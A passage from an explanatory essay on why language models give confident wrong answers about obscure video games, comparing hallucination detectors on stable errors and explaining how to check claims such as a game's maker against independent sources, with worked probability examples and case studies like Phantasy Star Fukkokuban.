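Repeated sampling can't detect an overgeneralised answer that the model gives every time. If a model wrongly names studio A as a game's maker in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer given ten times.

How often repeated samples give the same answer depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the program picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives studio A a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among 49 other studios, each with a name one token long. At a temperature of 1, fifteen samples will all name studio A 21% of the time. At 0.5, they will do so 99.6% of the time. If there is no pattern and all 50 studios are equally likely,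 fifteen matching answers are practically impossible at either setting.

A common setting for these tests can therefore make a 90% tendency look like certainty, while pure guesses remain easy to spot. Raising the temperature would reveal some of the model's uncertainty about G. But if the model relied on the same pattern for a new sequel that studio A did make, its answers would vary just as much.

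Tan and colleagues compared several detectors on such stable errors and on errors that varied. They took each model's most likely answer, drew fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as stable only if all sixteen answers had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Stable errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
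| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Internal numbers of the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Internal numbers of two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost guaranteed to collapse, since the team chose the stable errors for their lack of variation. The other rows are more informative. Stable errors also tend to have high probabilities, and models often call them true when asked. The model's internal numbers still separate many of them from right answers, but less well than before. Detectors trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, did worse still, scoring 0.69 to 0.79. A detector trained on general questions might have the same trouble with games.

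Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors, or even slightly more. If this trend continues in larger models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be stable, and repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of them.

Tan and colleagues don't know what causes stable errors, but suggest they may come from widespread misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. Falsehoods copied from the training text are stable too, so we can't tell from the results how many of the errors came from overgeneralising. The questions also weren't about knockoffs.

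### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then added text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a big school project, which made the model get some of the questions wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those errors passed the certainty threshold the team had chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones.

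Post-training made the problem of confident errors worse. In one test, the base version of Mistral assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors. The chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors. The team also tested three ways of withholding uncertain answers, and the one that measured how much repeated samples differed let through the most errors.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with more natural wording. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The researchers found that 9% to 43% of errors about known facts were confident.

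Those percentages are shares of the errors, not of all the answers. The realistic wordings led to errors on about 4% to 11% of the questions that the models had consistently answered correctly. Even at the top of both ranges, the models would give a confident wrong answer to fewer than 5% of these questions, though they could answer all of them.

*HACK* calls a confident error about something the model never learned an "uninformed guess". If the model has learned nothing about G and names studio A because of the title, its error is an uninformed guess. If it has learned that studio B made G but says "studio A" when the question adds details that the two games share, its error is the kind that Simhi's team measured. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* explicitly leaves uninformed guesses to later work, so its figure of 10% to 40% can't be used as an estimate for games that a model has never read about.

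The distinction also affects a developer's chance of correcting an error after detecting it. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal numbers towards those typical of right answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had got wrong in all six attempts.

Choosing the answer a model gives most often can lower its accuracy. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to CoDA, by having the model choose the most consistent of its own sampled replies. This lowered accuracy in 9 of 14 comparisons. The researchers suggest that the method reinforces the common answer, which was usually wrong in these tests.

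### Letting a second model read the answer

The last row of the table on stable errors comes from a detection method that Tan and colleagues built to address the problem. The first model writes an answer, and a second model reads the question and the answer. Separate detectors score the two models' internal numbers, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. This takes much less computation than drawing ten more samples because the second model doesn't have to write anything.

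A detector using Qwen2.5 7B's own internal numbers identified the model's stable errors on science questions with an AUC of 0.825. Adding the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUC to 0.879, but Llama's numbers alone gave 0.874, so most of the improvement came from using a larger model that was less likely to share the error. Adding the numbers of a Llama model with only 3 billion weights to Qwen's still raised the AUC to 0.845.

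Checking an answer with a second model works because different models often make different stable errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That figure comes from general questions, and the rate could be higher for knockoffs. Both models were probably trained on far more text about F than about G, and if the second model also associates the title with studio A, it may not flag the answer as wrong.

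## How can a claim be checked against independent sources?

Checking an answer such as "G is a copy of F, made by studio S" requires evidence that would still be right if the model were wrong. A photograph of G's box is independent in this way, but a second model may not be, because it learned from much the same text and can make the same mistake.

### One claim at a time

The answer contains four claims: a game called G exists, studio S made it, it came out after F, and its makers copied F. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. A single source is rarely enough to check all four, so each claim needs its own check.

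The first check is whether G exists, because the other claims depend on it. Searching for the exact title alone works best, since adding "studio S" or "F" brings up pages about S and F that may not mention G. A game's title can also be spelled several ways. Databases list the *Phantasy Star* cartridge as both "Fukkokuban" and "Fukkoku-ban", and Japanese pages write 復刻版.

The claim about the maker can be ambiguous, because one company may develop a game and another publish it. NMK developed *Mahjong Daireikai* and Jaleco published it, so a source that lists only Jaleco doesn't contradict an answer that names NMK. The checker should compare the first release dates of F and G, because comparing G with a later port of F can make the original look like the copy.

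Copying is the hardest claim to establish. *Sumplete* resembled two earlier games, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT took its rules from either. Better evidence would be a statement by the makers, a court case, or a review from the time that compares the two games. Such evidence can also correct a claim of copying. In the credits for *2048*, Cirulli says it is based on *1024* by Veewo Studio and conceptually similar to *Threes*, so calling it a copy of *Threes* leaves out *1024*.

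### Where to look first

The best evidence is usually the game itself, including its title screen, credits, box and manual. The publisher's page comes next, followed by reviews from the time of release and then databases whose editors cite their evidence.

This order has exceptions. Counterfeit cartridges often carry the original maker's name, so a box can prove that a game exists but name the wrong maker. A publisher may list only the games it still sells. Reviewers have played the game, but they may have taken the maker's name or the release date from a press release. A database with scans of the box and manual is more useful than its rank suggests, because readers can inspect the packaging without owning the game.

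### What a second source is worth

Two sources are independent if a mistake in one would not cause the same mistake in the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that S made G, and that a source is nine times as likely to name S if S made the game as if it didn't. Finding S in one such source multiplies the odds by 9, making them 9 to 1, or 90%. Finding S in a second, independent source multiplies them by 9 again, to 81 to 1, or about 98.8%.

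If the second source was simply copied from the first, it would name S whether or not S made the game. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 90%, as it would after a hundred copies.

Often a reader can't tell whether a source is a copy. Let c be the probability that it is, and suppose that an independent source names S with a probability of 0.9 if S made G and 0.1 if it didn't. Once the first source has named S, finding S in the second multiplies the odds by

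(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Chance that the second source is a copy | Probability that S made G |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The starting odds matter too. A title that a model added to fill out a list might have only a 10% chance of being real. One source of this quality would raise that to 50%, and two independent ones would raise it to 90%.

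### Tracing one cartridge

The claim to check is that Sega released *Phantasy Star Fukkokuban* for the Mega Drive in 1994 as a remake with new graphics.

The game's existence and publisher are easy to confirm. Sega Retro has scans of the box, cartridge and manual, and gives the product code G-4534. The site's editors cite two sources for the game's genre: the box and Sega's own online list of Mega Drive software, which the Internet Archive saved in July 2020.

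The release year, 1994, is also well supported. The Japanese magazine *Beep! MegaDrive* rated the cartridge in an issue dated 8 March 1994, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, a reference work with its own editors, gives the same year for the Mega Drive version. The exact day is less certain. Grouvee, a site where players catalogue their games, gives 2 May 1994, about eight weeks after that issue. Magazines do review games before release, so the date may be right, but it needs confirmation from a Japanese source of the time.

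The claim about new graphics is false. Sega Retro and the blog Nicole Express both describe the cartridge as merely the Master System version, but they count as one source on this point because Sega Retro's footnote for the statement cites a 2021 post on the blog. The scans on Sega Retro don't depend on the blog.

Other pages share text, so they can't each be counted as a separate source. The entries on LaunchBox and Retro Replay have almost the same sentences as Sega Retro, including a comparison with the Power Base Converter, an adapter for playing Master System games on the Mega Drive. NextQuest's *Phantasy Star Fukkoku-ban* and the entries on Grouvee, Lutris and the online shop GOG share a different description. All four attribute to "many forums and collectors" the claim that only 10,000 copies exist, but because they use the same sentence, they support the claim no more than one page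 would.

According to the same description, the cartridge was identical to the Master System version except that it lacked the FM sound. The game data could still have been the same, because the FM music needs a sound chip that the Mega Drive doesn't have.

The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about unused and altered material in games, and Sega Retro give different accounts of how the cartridge works. A note on The Cutting Room Floor suggests that the cartridge does not hold exactly the same data as the other one and enters Master System mode through software, whereas Sega Retro attributes the switch to the wiring. In the AtariAge forum thread *Master System ROM in a Genesis repro*, TheDevil'sCompass (2021) points to photographs of the circuit board on the fan site SMS Power. The photographs could help settle the wiring question, and comparing the data on the two cartridges would show whether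 it is identical.

The wikis' disagreement doesn't support the claim about a remake, because both describe a cartridge that runs in Master System mode. It makes their agreement on that point slightly more convincing, since an editor who had copied the other wiki would probably have copied its explanation too. The most direct evidence is still the blogger's comparison of the two title screens, which anyone with both cartridges can repeat.

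### When finding nothing means something

Suppose a game G has a 50% chance of existing, and a catalogue lists 95% of the real games of its kind. If G is not in the catalogue, the probability that it exists falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If the catalogue lists only 30% of such games, the probability falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or about 41%.

Sega and its fans have catalogued official Mega Drive cartridges thoroughly, so a supposed official cartridge that appears in none of their lists probably never existed. But a phone game that its maker withdrew after a week may be in no catalogue at all. To estimate how much a catalogue covers, someone can look up ten real games about as obscure as G is supposed to be. If nine of them are listed, G's absence is strong evidence that G never existed, but if only three are, G may be real and just missing from the catalogue.

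How much a failed search counts against a claim also depends on how well known the game is supposed to be. Gemini supposedly called *King K. Rool's Krazy Kartoon Kapers* a well-known unreleased game. Such a game would have left many traces, so finding none is strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would mean much less for a game that supposedly sold 200 copies.

A game obscure enough to be missing from one database is likely to be missing from others for the same reason, so five failed searches are weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than five independent checks would be. When coverage is poor, failed searches support only the conclusion "no record found".

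### Models that imagine the same things

Asking a second model is quicker than searching, but models can agree about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had one model write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, marking one of the four options as correct, and had another model answer them. One question was about which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist in physics.

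The team used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. Each wrote 40 questions on each of 17 academic subjects, 8,840 in total. Each model wrote half of its questions directly. For the other half, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then a question based on it, but the answering model never received the paragraph.

Random guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time. When the models answered, they matched it 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% on questions based on a paragraph. They also declined to answer the paragraph-based questions far less often. Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious model, answered 44% of the direct questions and 87% of the paragraph-based ones.

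Some of the agreement comes from clues in the options. In questions based on a paragraph, for example, the marked option was often the longest. The researchers tried 340 questions and matched the marked option 35% of the time on direct questions and 55% on the others, so people can use such clues too, though less well than the models. Always choosing the longest option did not reproduce the models' scores.

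The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Google searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts. Most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance, even one with 20 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues think newer models agree mainly because they learn from very similar text and extend its patterns in similar ways, but they have not tested this directly.

The newest of these models came out in 2024, and models can agree more easily when choosing from four options than when naming a studio unprompted. Tan and colleagues found much less agreement on general questions, where one model repeated only 9.6% of another's stable errors. If a second model agrees with 90% of true answers and 9.6% of false ones, its agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 90%. If it instead agrees with 54% of false answers, the probability rises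 only to 62.5%. Nobody has measured how often models agree on false answers about knockoffs, where both models would have the same famous game to generalise from.

### When the search result is also invented

A web search can return another model's invention. The false article about *Fukkokuban* ranked third in the blogger's DuckDuckGo results, after the long-established site GameFAQs and The Cutting Room Floor. For *Mahjong Daireikai*, a false article was the only Japanese source she could find. If a chatbot guesses what a game is like from its title, a published article based on another model's guess from the same title will seem to confirm the chatbot's answer.

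The original invention can also come from a person. In December 2024 Willison searched Google for "encanto 2", and an AI Overview described a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, two directors and a release date in the previous August. The description came from Idea Wiki, the fan site that was also the source of *Bugsnax 2*. Anyone who treated the Overview and the wiki as two sources would have counted the same fan's idea twice. Opening the link would expose the error, because the wiki states that its contributors make up sequels.

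Established publications are safer, but they make such mistakes too. The blogger behind Nicole Express notes that the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article in February 2026 because it contained fabricated quotations. In May 2026 Willison quoted a *New York Times* editors' note about a reporter who had presented an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as the politician's own words.

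These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often a search for an obscure game returns a machine-written page. The best protection is a source from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such a source is very unlikely to repeat a chatbot's invention, although it may contain human errors. The 1994 magazine, Sega's software list and the AtariAge thread are all older than that. A website's owner can put any date on a page, so a copy in the Internet Archive is better evidence of the page's age than the date printed on it.

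### Programs that search for evidence

In 2024 a team led by Jerry Wei at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a program that automates part of this procedure. A language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one so it makes sense on its own. It then sends several queries to Google and checks whether the results support the fact. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters 72% of the time. The team examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 of them. If the same share holds for the rest, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts (28% × 24%), plus any that both it and the raters got wrong.

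SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters, but it relies on Google's search results. It would probably mark claims about a forgotten knockoff as unsupported, and it might accept the claim about weather effects in *Fukkokuban* because of the false article.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. So does the system that writes Google's AI Overviews, one of which gave the false tip about *Trash Goblin*. The AI company Oumi tested the Overviews for the *New York Times*, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3.

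The links became less useful over the same period. Among the correct answers, the share that Oumi could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that about 40% of all answers in February were both correct and verifiable from their links, down from about 54% in October, even though the newer system's answers were more likely to be right.

Google says the study has "serious holes". One weakness is that Oumi checked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes. The *New York Times* report, which the Miami Herald carried, says Google may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. The Decoder notes that the study doesn't compare the Overviews with ordinary search results. Since Wikipedia covers most of SimpleQA's questions, accuracy is probably below 91% for obscure games.

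The type of site an Overview cites is only a weak sign of whether its answer is wrong. Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources that Oumi recorded, and Reddit was the fourth. The Overviews cited Facebook in 5% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones. If 9% of all answers are wrong, then about 12% of the answers that cite Facebook are wrong.

A study with human judges found more problems, but it dealt with news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

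Search Engine Journal reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, mostly with their sources, compared with at most 37% for each of the other assistants. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* mentions that ChatGPT was still naming Francis as the current pope months after his death. The 20% would be a poor estimate for games, because the maker of a 1994 game doesn't change daily as news does. The problems with sources are more relevant, because they make any answer harder to check.

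Search seems to help with invented names. Jung and Gonen noticed that the web versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstained after searching for a made-up name, probably because the search found nothing. They give no rate. They also warn that search may help less with rare things that do exist, because the model may find a few results and still invent the details. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about something real, and the model may wrongly abstain.

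Willison points out that following every link in a report from OpenAI's Deep Research, which reads dozens of websites and writes a long report, also won't reveal important facts that its searches missed. A list of F's copies could have a sound reference for every entry and still omit half of them.

### Leaving the page

Reading a suspicious page closely is a poor way to judge it, because a false article can be as well written as a true one. In 2017 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by features such as its design. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others had written about the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

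The blogger behind Nicole Express did a similar check on Press Start Gaming, which presents itself as a source of "high-quality reviews". Its footer named a company called Cloud Gears Media. She found a marketing firm but couldn't be sure it was the same company. She concluded that the site almost certainly existed to earn money from advertisements and sponsored posts.

However, a source's reputation is only a rough guide to its reliability on obscure games. The best account of *Mahjong Daireikai* is on the personal blog of someone who has played the game, and a reader who trusted only large websites would miss it.

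Caulfield teaches lateral reading as part of a method called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Caulfield's *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* adapts SIFT to assistants that search the web. The user first enters the claim to give the assistant context, largely ignores the reply, and then asks for the evidence for and against the claim. For G, the user would then ask, "What is the evidence for and against studio S having made G?"

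Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photograph that people wrongly identify as the pilot Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode usually recognised the error but sometimes repeated it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence on both sides, the reply started out neutral and ended with the conclusion that the photograph was a fake. Simply asking "Are you sure?" was much less useful in a test that Caulfield calls very minimal.

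Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests, using a program he had built to grade the replies. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the replies on average, and questions about evidence worked best for his purposes. But he doesn't say how large the improvement was, and he did the work while helping Google with teaching material for AI Mode. He tested specific claims, for which he could work out in advance what a good reply should contain. He hasn't tested open questions, which would include "Which games copied F?", though he expects the method to help with them too.

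A follow-up question is useful mainly because it may turn up better sources for the user to open. A second reply that agrees with the first is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same model and may rely on the same web pages. Caulfield recommends then tracing the source of anything that a person plans to share or that has serious consequences. In his example, about a chain of bowling alleys, many of the citations were to Reddit, and he would want to know where a figure of $60,000 came from before relying on it. Another of his prompts asks for the most recent information on a subject, but for an old game it makes more sense to ask for the earliest, since a magazine from 1994 can't contain a chatbot's mistake.
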